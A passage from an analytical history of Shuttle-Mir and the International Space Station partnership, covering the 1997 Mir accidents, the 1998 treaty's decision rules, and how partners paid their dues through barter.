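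In early reports, the blame tended to fall on one person or organization, and Russian officials faulted Tsibliyev. In September, the joint commission, made up of Stafford's team and a Russian panel under Vladimir Utkin, questioned Energia, the cosmonaut training center and other Russian organizations. It found more than a dozen contributing causes. Stafford thought that Tsibliyev had made one slightly wrong input at the end but that the real fault lay in how planners had set up the test. Not all the key operational organizations had taken part in the safety review before the test.

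The bonus system may also have encouraged risk. Gross's American sources told her that cosmonauts earned an extra $1,000 for a manual docking or a spacewalk. She also cited a news report that Russian officials had stripped the cosmonaut Gennady Strekalov of benefits in 1995 for refusing a spacewalk he considered unsafe. He later won back some of his pay. The commission's findings do not link the bonus to the collision.

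### The decision to send another astronaut

James Sensenbrenner, chairman of the House science committee, and George Brown, its senior Democrat, asked Gross in July to examine the program. A bill the House had passed in April would have barred further long stays on Mir until NASA certified, after an independent review, that the station met American safety standards. But the Senate had not acted on the bill, AIP reported, so the provision did not bind NASA.

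Gross had less than two months and did not determine whether Mir was safe. She concentrated on how NASA made the decision. The agency weighed the danger aboard Mir against the effect on American-Russian relations and its own need for at least six shuttle flights to keep its workforce in practice. Some current and former employees told her that the goal of preserving the partnership had weakened risk assessment. Some, including people who considered the missions safe, feared that frank criticism would hurt their careers. Other employees defended the process as the best available to guests on another country's station.

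Critics also questioned whether Stafford's team was independent, because of its perceived ties to the head of the Johnson Space Center, which ran the program. Goldin had asked for two more checks. Ralph Jacobson, a retired general, led a closer examination of Mir for Stafford, and Young's group reviewed Gross's criticisms. On 19 September, Stafford and Utkin said the risk was still within the program's original limits. Stafford's team voted unanimously to continue.

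Goldin announced his approval on 25 September, hours before Atlantis launched with Wolf aboard. At a briefing that day (NASA, 1997), he said the decision should not rest on politics. Young reported that NASA had assessed every safety issue Gross raised. Young considered the fire and the loss of pressure isolated events that were not caused by Mir's age. Stafford said the risk was no greater than on earlier missions.

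Young's distinction was reasonable, since the canister was new and the collision came from a badly planned test. Stafford's comparison is less reassuring, because NASA had accepted the earlier risk without a rigorous analysis. Wolf and Thomas came home safely, although in February 1998 smoke from an overheated air scrubber raised carbon monoxide high enough to give some of the crew headaches and nausea. Their safe return doesn't show whether the decision was sound, because even an unwise flight will usually end safely if disasters are rare.

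### What the missions showed about trust

Brown told the September hearing that Phase One had been "enormously successful." He said its purposes included building the close working relationships that the new station would require. Lengyel, in *Capturing and Transferring Lessons Learned for Risk Reduction*, similarly describes it as a program to build joint technical, operational and managerial experience. The space writer James Oberg argues that NASA studies had played down the value of joint work on Mir until diplomacy made it attractive, and that experts then looked for uses to justify it. He may be right that the justification came later, but the docking procedures and medical boards were real gains. Much of the favorable evidence, however, comes from the agencies that ran the program.

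The missions gave strong evidence of competence. Nine dockings succeeded, and Russian crews repeatedly restored failing systems. The first three Americans to live on Mir praised the cosmonauts' inventiveness. But the collision exposed poor planning on the ground, so NASA had more reason to trust Russian crews to make repairs than to trust Russian managers to plan a new experiment.

Evidence of good faith is more mixed. Moscow was slow to report the fire and restricted technical information. On 11 August 1997, Frank Culbertson, NASA's manager for the program, was still asking Energia to let the Americans become "more active participants" in planning and reviewing work on Mir. On 22 August, the Russians changed the cosmonaut assigned to a repair inside Spektr without consulting NASA, although the task affected Foale's safety. Yet Russian organizations did open the collision to joint investigation,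 and NASA gained a say in Russian decisions that it had lacked in June. The commission then recommended that experts from both countries review any new experimental operation affecting flight safety, and Stafford said all the partners would have to approve operations close to the new station.

Russia also had good reasons to cooperate whether or not it could be trusted, because NASA was paying for the missions and its shuttles were supplying Mir. The new station would require Russia to finance its own hardware, and it was already falling behind on that. At the same hearing, Sensenbrenner complained that Russia had repeatedly broken promises to fund its share, and the service module was late in the same years. Phase One tested Russia mainly as a paid supplier, so success on Mir was weak evidence that Russia would later fund its own part of the station.

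Continued American participation is also poor evidence of trust. By August 1997 NASA had spent 80 percent of the money for the phase. It could not recover that money, so the spending gave Goldin no reason to risk another astronaut, but leaving would save little. The right question was whether NASA could learn enough from two more stays to justify the remaining cost and danger.

### Could the United States have stopped?

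NASA could have left Mir. Every shuttle mission went through readiness reviews, and Goldin could have kept Wolf on the ground. Gross set out four options: continue as before; limit Americans to visits while a shuttle was docked; withdraw them until conditions improved; or end Phase One and move on to Phase Two. She thought none would affect the budget much.

All four kept Russia in the new station. Sensenbrenner and Brown had asked Gross only about Mir, so she had no reason to propose expelling a partner. But nobody else was responsible for deciding at the end of the trial whether to expel one. The Gore-Chernomyrdin commission had ordered a joint review of the Mir flights, and the two agencies limited it to safety and reliability. The 1994 contract covered work for Phase Two as well as Phase One. Under the December 1993 protocol, the first Russian and American station modules were to join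 in orbit in 1997, the same year the original series of Mir flights was due to end.

The trial therefore worked much better as practice for the joint station than as a way to decide whether Russia should be a partner. It exposed problems on a station NASA could leave, early enough to change procedures for the next one. But by the time of the 1997 accidents, both countries were building hardware for a joint station, and rejecting Russia would have meant redesigning it or replacing the Russian parts. The governments signed the new station agreement on 29 January 1998, days after Thomas arrived on Mir. He landed on 12 June, and Russia launched the FGB, by then named Zarya, on 20 November.

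## Who decides: the 1998 agreements and the American managing role

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states signed the Intergovernmental Agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. Article 1 of the English text, printed in the Dutch treaty series as *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998), describes a "genuine partnership" that works "under the lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination." Under the same article, the American and Russian elements together form the station's foundation, so the United States would manage a station whose basic systems it only partly owned.

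### Three tiers with NASA at the center

The treaty sets out the partners' main rights and duties. The partners carry it out through four memorandums of understanding, each between NASA and one other partner. NASA signed with Russia, Europe and Canada on the same day as the treaty, and with Japan on 24 February. Below these, implementing arrangements between the agencies cover particular tasks. Each arrangement must conform to the memorandum above it, and each memorandum to the treaty.

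The treaty took more than three years to enter into force. Japan, Russia and the United States all had to complete their domestic procedures first (Covert 2002, *Commitment and Compliance in the Evolution of the ISS Program*). It took effect for those three countries and Canada on 27 March 2001 (Gantt 2002, *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law*). By then crews had been living on the station for almost five months under an interim arrangement that the governments had signed along with the treaty. The European governments were still relying on it in October 2002.

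Each of the four memorandums is between NASA and one other partner, so Russia and Europe, for example, have no station memorandum with each other. Any change to a memorandum needs NASA's signature. Partners outside that memorandum have a say only if the text being changed records one of their own rights or duties, in which case they must consent in writing.

Disagreements over design follow the same pattern. Each agency takes its case to a committee it shares with NASA, and a third agency can join the meeting only if both chairs agree. Any partner can call a wider review to discuss progress, but the two-agency committee still decides the complaint. This makes it harder for the smaller partners to combine against an American decision. They can still deal with one another directly, as Japan and ESA did when they traded equipment racks for a freezer.

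The partners also chose not to create a separate organization. Gantt describes the station as a contractual venture between governments, which needs one of them to act as project manager. NASA employs the officials who manage the station as a whole, and they answer to the American president and Congress. ESA, by contrast, has its own staff and a director general who answer to all its member states.

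The memorandums were less certain to be legally binding than the treaty. Covert notes that NASA considers its memorandums binding under international law, but that governments have often treated such documents as gentlemen's agreements. This matters because the memorandums contain the rules for breaking a deadlock. The station's memorandums are probably less open to doubt than most agency agreements, since the treaty itself commits the partners to follow them in managing the station.

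### The division of duties

Under Article 7, every partner manages its own program, engineers its own elements and writes the detailed safety requirements for them. The United States also has overall responsibility for management, engineering, safety requirements and day-to-day coordination, much as NASA had under the 1988 memorandum. The other partners must support it in this work.

Under Article 7, a partner that provides an element may decide a design question by itself if the question concerns only that element and the agreed program documents do not cover it. But those documents cover a great deal, including the requirements for every element and the connections between them.

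Responsibility for safety is split in a similar way. Under NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, Russia certifies that its own segment and cargo are safe, using documents and processes both agencies have agreed on, and NASA certifies the station as a whole. NASA had no such overall responsibility on Mir, where each country certified its own vehicles. NASA also decides what to do in an emergency if the partners have no procedure for it and cannot agree in time, but it must carry out that decision using steps the partners agreed on in advance.

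### What the NASA chair may decide alone

Article 7 of the 1998 intergovernmental agreement makes consensus the goal for decisions. The partners' memorandums contain the rules for when the partners cannot reach consensus, and the memorandum with Russia has separate rules for decisions about the station's design and its operation.

During design and assembly, a control board chaired by NASA sets the station's requirements, the order of assembly and the connections between elements. The chair must seek consensus but can decide without it. Russia can then appeal to the committee that NASA and RSA chair together. The two co-chairs must decide jointly, so NASA cannot win the appeal by itself. While the appeal is pending, Russia need not apply the decision to its own elements, but NASA may go ahead with its own. Russia might therefore delay applying the decision and still find that NASA had already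 built its side of a connection.

The highest body for operations is the Multilateral Coordination Board. All five partners sit on it, and NASA also chairs it. Two panels below it plan how the partners run and use the station. The panels can act only by consensus, and they send any issue they cannot agree on to the board. If the board cannot agree in time, its chair may decide.

Three rules limit this power. The chair cannot change rights that the memorandum specifically gives a partner. A partner that disputes a decision can ask for consultations and, until those end, refuse to carry out the decision on its own elements, though work normally continues elsewhere on the station. The chair cannot settle issues that are mainly political, which the partners have to resolve through consultation, first between officials and then between the heads of the agencies. The text's two examples are whether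 an outside country may use a laboratory and whether a proposed use is peaceful.

The memorandum that NASA and ESA signed on the same day has almost identical rules for both boards, so ESA formally has the same right as Russia to appeal and to hold back its own hardware. The main differences are in the surrounding provisions.

| Subject | Russia | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification for the partner's segment | NASA and RSA sign it jointly | NASA and ESA sign it jointly, but the NASA-chaired control board then controls it |
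| Mission control | Moscow runs the Russian elements and shares in commanding the whole station, as agreed with NASA | ESA runs functions specific to its own elements |
| Planning of research | Russia takes part in NASA's coordinating center only as later arrangements provide | ESA takes part and sends staff |
| Crew places | The same number as NASA while the crew is three; three of seven places later | A share of the four places that Russia does not hold |
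| Use of its own laboratories | All of it | 51 percent |

The Russian specification still has to meet the station-wide requirements that the control board approves. But Russia kept much more of its program outside NASA's management than Europe did. Moscow's share in command was especially important because the Moscow and Houston control centers jointly control the station's path and orientation. NASA coordinates their joint work, but the memorandum does not let Houston take over Moscow's functions when the two disagree.

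Crew selection is also outside the NASA chair's usual powers. A panel of all the partners sets the standards for choosing, training and certifying crew members. The panel has a rotating chair and decides everything by consensus. Once aboard, the whole crew works under one commander and one schedule.

### Ownership and jurisdiction

Under Article 6, each partner owns the elements it provides, and Article 5 requires it to register them as its space objects. International space law gives the registering state jurisdiction and control over those objects. ESA registers and owns Europe's elements on behalf of the European governments. Partners also keep jurisdiction over their own nationals aboard, so an American astronaut remains under US jurisdiction while in a Russian module.

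Patent law likewise treats work done inside an element as if it took place on the territory of the state that registered it. For a European element, any participating European state may treat the work as done on its own territory.

A partner must still let the others use the elements it owns, as the agreements provide, and follow the common management procedures. It must notify the others before transferring an element to anyone, and it needs their consent if the new owner would be a country outside the partnership or a company under such a country's jurisdiction. Russia, for instance, could not sell a module to China without the other partners' consent.

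The station's first module, the FGB, counts as an American element because NASA paid for it, but Russia launched it, operates it in orbit and supplies its spare parts. If the two countries had fallen out, owning the module would not have given NASA the staff or procedures to run it.

Under Article 16, the partners also waive most claims against one another and one another's contractors for damage arising from station work. The waiver does not cover willful misconduct, intellectual property disputes or injury claims by individuals. Without the waiver, connecting expensive hardware to another country's module would have carried a much larger legal risk, and any accident could have led to a dispute over fault.

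### The flight of Dennis Tito

The rules were tested within weeks of the treaty's entry into force. Russia wanted to fly Dennis Tito, a wealthy American who was paying for the trip, to the station in April 2001. He would travel on a "taxi" flight, which would bring a fresh Soyuz to serve as the crew's lifeboat. The partners had been arguing about Tito since January. The decision paper of the Multilateral Coordination Board (2001) lists the objections of the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada: Tito had not completed the training in the crew panel's draft guidelines, the flight would arrive at a busy time, and the legal and administrative preparations were inadequate.

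On 20 April Russia asked the board for an exemption. The NASA chair sent the request to the crew panel for a recommendation. The board met on 23 and 24 April and unanimously approved the flight, on several conditions. Tito had trained only for the Russian elements, so he would have limited access to the others. He and the Russian agency also accepted extra safety training and terms on liability. NASA rearranged the resident crew's schedule so that they would do only essential work and minimal research during the visit. The crew panel had until June to finish its standards for all future crew members, including passengers.

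Each side had some power to block the other. Russia could not approve Tito for the whole station alone, because crew standards required consensus. If the board had deadlocked, its NASA chair might have treated the flight as a technical safety question and refused permission. Russia could then have disputed the ruling and declined to apply it to Russian elements while the partners consulted. Russia also owned the spacecraft, and Article 12 gives each partner access to the station with its own compatible vehicles. NASA could more easily keep Tito out of the American modules than off the station, and the settlement came close to excluding him from those modules alone.

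Russia did ask for permission, which suggests that the board's approval mattered. In return, the other partners got restrictions on this visitor and a promise of rules for later ones. But their unanimous vote is weak evidence that they thought the flight was safe. They voted days before a launch that their own crew needed, and wrote only that the precautions would reduce "some of the added risk." The paper is also a diplomatic record, so it leaves out whatever pressure preceded the agreement.

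### What the lead role was worth against Russia

The leverage a partner gained from its right to withhold its own hardware depended on how much the station needed that hardware. If ESA had refused to apply a decision to its laboratory, the refusal would have disrupted research, including American research, but the station would have kept flying. Russia was responsible for reboost and for the docked Soyuz lifeboat, so a Russian refusal could threaten the orbit or the crew. NASA could also refuse decisions on its own elements, and the Russian segment used American electricity, but NASA could not punish Russia by damaging the station without damaging its own program.

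Congress tried to strengthen NASA's position with a law, described by Covert, under which NASA should seek to reduce a partner's use of the station if that partner willfully breaks its promise to supply hardware. She objects that NASA faces no similar penalty for breaking a promise. Her criticism of the law is fair, although the memorandum with Russia lets the partners meet to consider cutting the rights of any member that fails in its operating duties, including NASA. Either penalty would have little force against Russia, because it kept full use of its own laboratories and controlled them from Moscow, so NASA had few Russian privileges to take away.

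NASA's control over its own program affected its older allies more than it affected Russia. The 1998 plan was for a crew of seven, once NASA had supplied a habitation module and a rescue vehicle for at least four people. In 2002 NASA withdrew from the rescue vehicle project for budgetary reasons. Covert warned that the larger crew was now unlikely in the near future, which put the partners' research plans at risk. Europe, Japan and Canada were to share the extra places with NASA, while Russia already had a firm claim to part of the three-person crew. Article 23 requires a partner to tell the others early about major design changes that may affect them. This gave the allies a basis for consultation, but they could not make Congress fund the vehicle.

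The "lead role" therefore gave the United States considerable power over the common plan but much less over Russian hardware. NASA could set the agenda, decide for the whole station when consensus failed, and proceed with its own elements, but it could not order Russia to fire an engine. Russia had no equivalent power to decide for the whole station, so the two were not equal managers, though NASA had to negotiate on matters vital to Russia's segment.

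### Adding to the station: Article 14 and Gateway

The United States had firmer control over the station's growth. Under Article 14, a partner that wants to add a capability must notify all the others and reach an agreement with the United States, so that the addition fits the overall program. It needs another partner's consent only if the addition affects that partner's elements or spacecraft. Russia therefore always needed American consent to expand beyond the agreed elements, while the United States needed Russian consent only when its additions affected Russian hardware. If several partners share an addition, the United States must be a party to their agreement.

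NASA later used this article for Gateway, a small station that it planned to put in orbit around the Moon. NASA and Japan's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of Japan* legally defines Gateway as an addition to the International Space Station, although the two would not have been physically connected. This let the parties keep the 1998 treaty's provisions on matters such as liability while dropping its articles on use, transportation and communications. It also gave them a way to proceed without Russia, since a station near the Moon would have had no obvious technical effect on Russian hardware in Earth orbit. International Space Station partners that did not join Gateway got no rights in it.

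When NASA and Japan wrote the memorandum, they still expected Russia to take part. It lists a Russian airlock for delivery in 2028 and refers to a planned agreement between NASA and Roscosmos, but Russia did not join. Supplying one airlock would have given Russia a much smaller role than it had on the existing station, and much less bargaining power.

NASA would have had more authority over Gateway than it has over the International Space Station. It was to chair the management boards at all three levels and could decide at each level if consensus failed. A partner could appeal a program decision only to another board chaired by NASA, whereas on the existing station a partner can appeal to a committee that it co-chairs. During a formal dispute, a partner could still hold back its own elements, but not in matters of safety or real-time operations, or if refusing would seriously harm the other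 partners. Houston was to have the only lead control center. The main exception to NASA's authority was use of Gateway by outsiders, which required every partner's consent.

The partners had little protection against NASA changing its mind. In the memorandum with Japan, both sides promised only "reasonable efforts" to carry out their responsibilities. By June 2026 NASA had canceled Gateway. Jones (2026), in *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*, reported that this decision and the cancellation of a joint mission to collect samples from Mars had exposed Europe's dependence on American choices. Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026) reported that ESA would keep building Gateway. By December ESA had a more modest plan, to study ways to reuse Gateway's living quarters, according to Infobae's *La ESA deberá seguir colaborando con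 la NASA para pisar la Luna* (2026). ESA wanted to fund this and other studies by redirecting €260 million, part of it from work that NASA had stopped unilaterally. It planned to put the request to its ministers in Rome on 15 December, with larger decisions to follow in 2028.

NASA has meanwhile shifted its focus to the lunar surface. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) reports plans for a base near the south pole and a crewed landing in 2028. In the two landing plans that NASA (2026) set out in October, the crew's capsule meets a commercial lander without stopping at a station. NASA still cooperates with Europe, and an Italian astronaut is due to fly on the 2027 test mission in Earth orbit. ESA (2026) says it aims to combine greater autonomy with international cooperation. Infobae reports that even if Europe can launch its own astronauts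 by 2036, they will reach only low Earth orbit and will still need NASA to land on the Moon.

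## Payment in kind: how contributions became rights of use

Europe builds the service module for Orion, the capsule NASA designed to take its crews beyond low Earth orbit, as payment in kind for using the space station. Under Article 9 of the Intergovernmental Agreement, a partner earned the right to use the station by supplying part of it. Article 15 called for the partners to keep cash transfers small and to settle what they owed in services or, where both sides agreed, by barter.

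Article 9 distinguishes user elements, which are places for research, such as a laboratory or an outdoor site for experiments, from infrastructure elements, which supply what the research needs, such as electricity or a robot arm. A partner that provides a laboratory keeps the use of it, minus a fixed share for the partners whose infrastructure supports it. Partners can barter or sell any part of their shares on terms they settle case by case. A partner needs the consent of all the others before it can let a country outside the partnership use a laboratory.

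### Laboratory space, power and crew time

The percentages are in the memorandums. Those in the table come from the 1998 memorandum between NASA and ESA and cover only the US segment. Russia has sole use of its own laboratories and keeps everything its infrastructure produces, apart from agreed transfers of electrical power, but it has no share in the other laboratories.

| Partner | Power and research time of the crew | American laboratories | European laboratory | Japanese laboratory |
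|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | – | – | 51% |
| Europe | 8.3% | – | 51% | – |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Europe and Japan each kept the use of just over half the space in the laboratories they paid for. NASA received almost all the rest in return for providing power and other services and for managing the program, which counts as a contribution under the memorandum. The lead role therefore brought NASA research space as well as authority. Canada supplied no laboratory but received a small share of the space in the other partners' laboratories in return for its robots.

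An experiment also needs electricity and an astronaut's time, which the partners divided separately. Europe could use half the space in its Columbus laboratory but had only 8.3 percent of the power and crew time. It could use that allotment anywhere in the US segment and trade for more. Partners could use other resources, such as cooling and data handling, without a fixed allotment. NASA (2013) describes the shares as the result of negotiated evaluations of what each partner contributed.

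In a crew of seven, Russia would hold three places and the other partners would divide the remaining four by the same percentages. Europe's 8.3 percent came to a third of one place, enough for one six-month stay every year and a half. Canada would get one about every five and a half years.

Rights of use did not include transport. Each partner had a right to cargo space in proportion to its allotment, but had to carry its experiments on its own vehicles or pay another partner to carry them.

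### What each partner owed

Article 15 makes each partner bear the cost of its own responsibilities. A partner maintains its own elements, pays for its own experiments, and cannot charge the others for what it spent developing its hardware. The remaining costs are for running the station as a whole. The agreements call these common system operations costs, and they include joint planning, mission control, and launching the crew and their food, water and air.

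The four partners in the US segment split their part of these costs in the same proportions as the power, so Europe, with 8.3 percent of the resources, was responsible for 8.3 percent of the costs. Russia was responsible for the costs of supporting its own segment. It would also perform some services for the other partners, which NASA and Russia agreed to settle by exchanging services.

A partner could work off its share by doing something useful for the station, if NASA agreed after consulting the other partners. Even the staff ESA sent to the joint planning and control teams counted toward its bill. Any balance ESA failed to work off would remain its debt and would not pass to NASA or another partner.

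Article 15 qualifies all these duties by making each partner's financial obligations "subject to its funding procedures and the availability of appropriated funds." Governments promised only to make their best efforts to obtain the money, and to notify and consult the others if they ran into trouble. This protected legislatures' control over spending, without which some governments might not have signed. But it also gave a government that tried and failed to get the money from its legislature a good defense against a charge of breaking the agreement.

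### Two nodes for a launch

Europe's first large debt was for launching its Columbus laboratory. NASA had agreed to launch Canada's robots without charge, but Europe and Japan had to pay for the shuttle flights that would carry their laboratories. In October 1997 NASA and ESA agreed that NASA would launch Columbus with its first experiments. In return, ESA would supply Nodes 2 and 3, which are modules that connect other modules, along with freezers, refrigerators for the crew's food, spare parts and software support. Both Columbus and the Japanese laboratory would attach to Node 2.

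The deal also helped ESA address an imbalance among its members. ESA tries to give each country contracts in proportion to what it pays in, and Italy had received too few. ESA therefore entrusted the nodes to the Italian Space Agency, which was already developing cargo modules for NASA, and said this would significantly reduce Italy's shortfall (ESA 1997). According to FlightGlobal, the Italian company Alenia was to build the nodes.

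ESA describes two early amendments to the terms, both of which followed requests from NASA. In August 2000 the agencies agreed that the nodes would take over functions that NASA had planned for its habitation module, the crew's living quarters. In exchange, NASA would take over from ESA the job of buying the American equipment for Node 3. ESA accepted the swap even though it left ESA worse off financially, because there were signs that the equipment would cost far more than NASA had estimated. ESA and the Italian agency then raised the budget for the nodes.

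NASA asked for more changes, and the agencies settled these in July 2002. This time NASA compensated ESA mainly by releasing it from work. ESA had promised nine refrigerators for the station, a spare and training units, and now had to deliver only one test unit. This was worth slightly less than NASA owed, so NASA added ten lockers, ten sets of drawers and a credit toward astronaut training.

The 2002 settlement also resolved a debt from another trade. ESA had offered NASA two cupolas, domed modules with windows, in return for shuttle transport for five European experiments. NASA dropped the second cupola before anyone signed the contract but kept its own obligations almost unchanged, so ESA owed it the difference. NASA canceled that debt as part of its payment for the new work on the nodes.

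### Cargo ships and the Orion module

Europe began to owe its share of the common costs only once Columbus was working in orbit. The 1998 schedule set the launch for October 2002, but Columbus did not launch until February 2008. The delay reduced what Europe had to supply. ESA (2004) announced a €1 billion contract to prepare for Columbus's operation and build six more Automated Transfer Vehicles (ATVs), uncrewed ships that carried cargo and could raise the station's orbit. ESA later cut the number of additional ATVs to four.

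At the end of 2008, SpaceNews reported that Europe owed NASA those four flights between 2010 and 2015. ESA expected to spend €1.778 billion completing and launching them, or about €445 million each. The four flights and the first ATV, which flew in 2008, eventually covered what Europe owed NASA until 2017.

SpaceNews reported in January 2013 that the two agencies valued Europe's share at about €150 million a year. If that is 8.3 percent of the total, the four partners' common costs were about €1.8 billion a year. At the same rate, Europe's bill from 2008 through 2016 would have been roughly €1.35 billion, well below the cost of the last four ships alone. The comparison is rough because the rate may have differed in earlier years, but it suggests that paying in cargo ships cost European taxpayers more than paying cash would have, even though the money went to European companies.

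ESA decided to stop after the fifth ATV, so it needed another way to pay its dues. It chose to adapt the ATV's technology for Orion's service module, which sits below the crew cabin and provides propulsion and electricity. ESA set its commitment at €455 million, about three years of dues at €150 million a year, and the module covered what it owed for 2017 to 2020. SpaceNews reported that ESA signed a fixed-price contract with Airbus in November 2014, worth €390 million, for one module and parts for a second.

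The arrangement also made NASA dependent on Europe. William Gerstenmaier, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, said it put ESA on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. He told reporters he was "not 100 percent comfortable," according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA-ESA Agreement on Orion Service Module is For Only One Unit*. NASA limited its risk by agreeing to only one complete module at first and by securing the intellectual property, so that an American company could build later ones. By then, ESA's ministers had approved only €250 million of the €455 million, so the funding clause left NASA exposed to European budgets too.

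The trade continued. By 2017 ESA was offering two more service modules and other technology to cover 2021 to 2024, according to SpaceNews. In February 2017 it signed a €200 million contract with Airbus for the next service module.

### Who set the prices

Most of these goods had no market. Nobody else was buying a Node 2, and only the shuttle could launch Columbus as designed. The treaty left the terms to the two sides in each trade, and they used different measures of value.

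Partners sometimes compared a trade with the cost of doing the work themselves. In 1996 ESA gave Russia a computer system for the Zvezda service module and received two docking systems for the ATV. Each agency supplied something it already knew how to make. ESA was adapting a system it had developed for Columbus, so it paid mainly for another copy. Developing its own docking system would have cost much more. Such a trade can leave both sides better off even if they never agree on a price for either item.

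Trades for shuttle flights were harder to judge because NASA and GAO still disagreed about how to price a flight. In 1999 GAO used an average cost of $435 million per flight, while NASA used a marginal cost of $84 million. GAO was estimating the station's running costs rather than pricing ESA's deal, but its method would make the launch of Columbus worth about five times as much as NASA's would. The two nodes that ESA traded for the launch could therefore look like a bargain for either NASA or Europe.

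GAO also doubted that payment in services would save NASA much money. If a partner launched cargo that the shuttle could have carried anyway, NASA would receive something of value on paper but would still have to pay for the shuttle program. NASA would save money only if the partner's flight let it avoid spending of its own.

The partners had a more formal process for common operations. Each year, their operations panel was to estimate the costs and propose a ceiling, which the Multilateral Coordination Board had to approve. This helped establish how much Europe owed, but NASA and ESA still had to negotiate how many cargo flights would cover the debt. NASA, the main creditor, had to approve every such offset, so it also helped decide what counted as payment.

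NASA's methods for estimating and documenting the value of its barter deals were too poor to show whether it had received its money's worth. Aviation Week's *NASA Can't Account for Value Of Goods and Services in ISS Barters* put the value of the deals in question at about $1.5 billion. The poor documentation is not evidence that NASA lost on the deals, but it meant that Congress could not check whether the exchanges were fair.

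### Three elements that NASA canceled

NASA had promised its partners the habitation module, the rescue vehicle and a module containing a large centrifuge, but it delivered none of them. The centrifuge would have spun plants and animals to imitate gravity, so that researchers could separate the effects of weightlessness from other effects of spaceflight.

A budget crisis in 2001 ended the first two. NASA disclosed large cost growth that year, and Congress had already capped the program's cost by law. According to SpaceRef, President George W. Bush's new administration removed the habitation module and told NASA to stop developing the rescue vehicle and its prototype, the X-38. NASA would build only a reduced station, which it called "core complete," and would consider additions after it had brought spending under control.

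The House wanted to add $275 million for the vehicle, but the final law provided only $40 million for the X-38 prototype and cut the station's budget by $75 million (Congressional Research Service, 2001). In August 2002 NASA told ESA that it had ended the X-38 as well. ESA had been supplying hardware, software and engineers for the prototype, and had hoped to arrange another barter involving the finished vehicle.

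Without the two elements, the station could hold only three people, because its one lifeboat was a Soyuz with three seats. Research was cut much more than crew size, because the astronauts had to do maintenance first. If running the station took two people, as planners had assumed in 1993, a crew of seven would have left five for research, while a crew of three left one. Congressional Research Service (2002) concluded that the reduced station would allow significantly less research and that this would affect every partner.

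Europe, Japan and Canada had the weakest claim to what was left. They were to receive places in the three-person crew later, but the memorandum left the adjustment to NASA and Russia and required those two to keep equal shares. According to Scientific American's *Lost in Space*, the partners "reacted furiously" and argued that three people could not carry out a serious research program.

NASA then canceled the centrifuge module in 2005, when the agency was short of money and shuttle flights. Japan was building the module for NASA under a barter, so NASA was canceling something it had accepted as payment. SpaceNews reported that NASA's decision to halt preparations for animal research on the station would also affect 15 NASA employees and 60 contractors at one research center in California.

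### What the partners could do about it

The partners had few remedies. One clause let them consider cutting the rights of a partner that failed to operate its elements or pay its share of common costs, but it did not mention failure to build an element. NASA could also cite the funding clause, since the administration and Congress had declined to provide the money. The partners could insist on consultations, but these would not get the habitation module built.

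The allies could still bargain. In November 2001 ESA's ministers confirmed that Europe would meet all its commitments and said they expected NASA to do the same. In July 2002 GAO found that NASA still had no agreement with its partners on the final layout, the sharing of research facilities or the division of costs. The following year, when GAO was also weighing the effects of grounding the shuttle fleet after the loss of Columbia, it warned that NASA might have to pay a larger share of the common costs. The allies therefore had some chance of paying less as compensation for the research time they had lost.

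Stronger retaliation would have hurt the allies more than NASA. Europe and Japan could have refused to deliver their laboratories, but they had already spent heavily on them and had no other station to attach them to. Refusing would have denied NASA nearly half of the space in each laboratory, at the expense of the main thing Europe and Japan had joined the program to get.

The smaller crew did less harm than the partners had feared. The crew rose to six in 2009, with two Soyuz craft as lifeboats. By then NASA had housed much of the equipment for a larger crew in the nodes that Italy was building for ESA, though nothing replaced the centrifuge module. Columbus and the Japanese laboratory had both arrived in 2008, so the three-person limit restricted work in them for only about a year. This was partly luck, because the laboratories were themselves years late. If they had arrived on the 1998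 schedule, they would have stood largely idle for much of the decade.

### The gains and costs of barter

Barter appealed to ESA mainly for political reasons. Money that would have gone to NASA went to European companies instead, and a European minister could more easily defend a contract in Turin or Bremen than a payment to NASA. In *No Exchange of Funds*, Veldhuyzen and Grifoni estimated the extra work for European industry at more than €300 million by September 1999. They worked for ESA and were defending its policy, and they acknowledged that nobody could calculate the total benefit until the projects were complete.

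European governments still argued over money under the barter system. At the 2008 ministerial meeting, the hardest debate was about the ATVs. ESA had cut its request by about €400 million, to €1.376 billion. France and Italy welcomed the lower figure, but Germany worried that ESA would face penalties if the builders delivered on time and ESA could not pay them. The ministers kept the lower budget and allowed ESA to ask for more if necessary. In 2014 Germany demanded that France and Italy restore their contributions and wanted to cap its own at 37.7 percent. Each dispute was about which European countries would pay and which would get the work. Paying in cash would have settled the second question, because there would have been no work to divide.

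Fixed terms were a more solid advantage. ESA knew in 1997 what it would have to deliver for the launch of Columbus, even if the price of a shuttle flight changed over the next decade. This protection was limited because the deal did not fix the specification of the nodes ESA would build in return, and NASA later changed them. ESA also acknowledges that a barter exposes each side to the other's delays.

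Trading sometimes prevented duplication and sometimes encouraged it. ESA and Russia each avoided developing something the other already had, and sharing freezers and equipment racks made the laboratories more compatible. However, Europe and Japan each developed their own supply ship, even though the American shuttle and Russia's Progress already served the station. The new ships gave the station useful backups and both partners new skills, but they were an expensive way to deliver supplies, as the price of the ATVs suggests.

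The partners sometimes paid each other in cash instead of bartering. From 2001 ESA paid Russia for seats on Soyuz flights, because Russia needed money more than it needed European hardware, and NASA later bought seats for the same reason. Barter works when each side makes something the other wants, but a partner whose government is not funding its program may be unable to use a module or a freezer, however fair the exchange.

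A partner that pays in hardware also has to keep finding something NASA wants. When Europe stopped building ATVs, it contributed to Orion instead, and its payments then depended on NASA's plans for the Moon as well as on the station. In early 2026, ESA was still looking for a way to cover its dues. It had asked companies to propose a commercial cargo flight, then withdrew the request in December. European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments* reports that ESA agreed on another barter with NASA instead, under which it will pay with a European service that carries cargo to and from orbit.

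## Technology sharing and export controls

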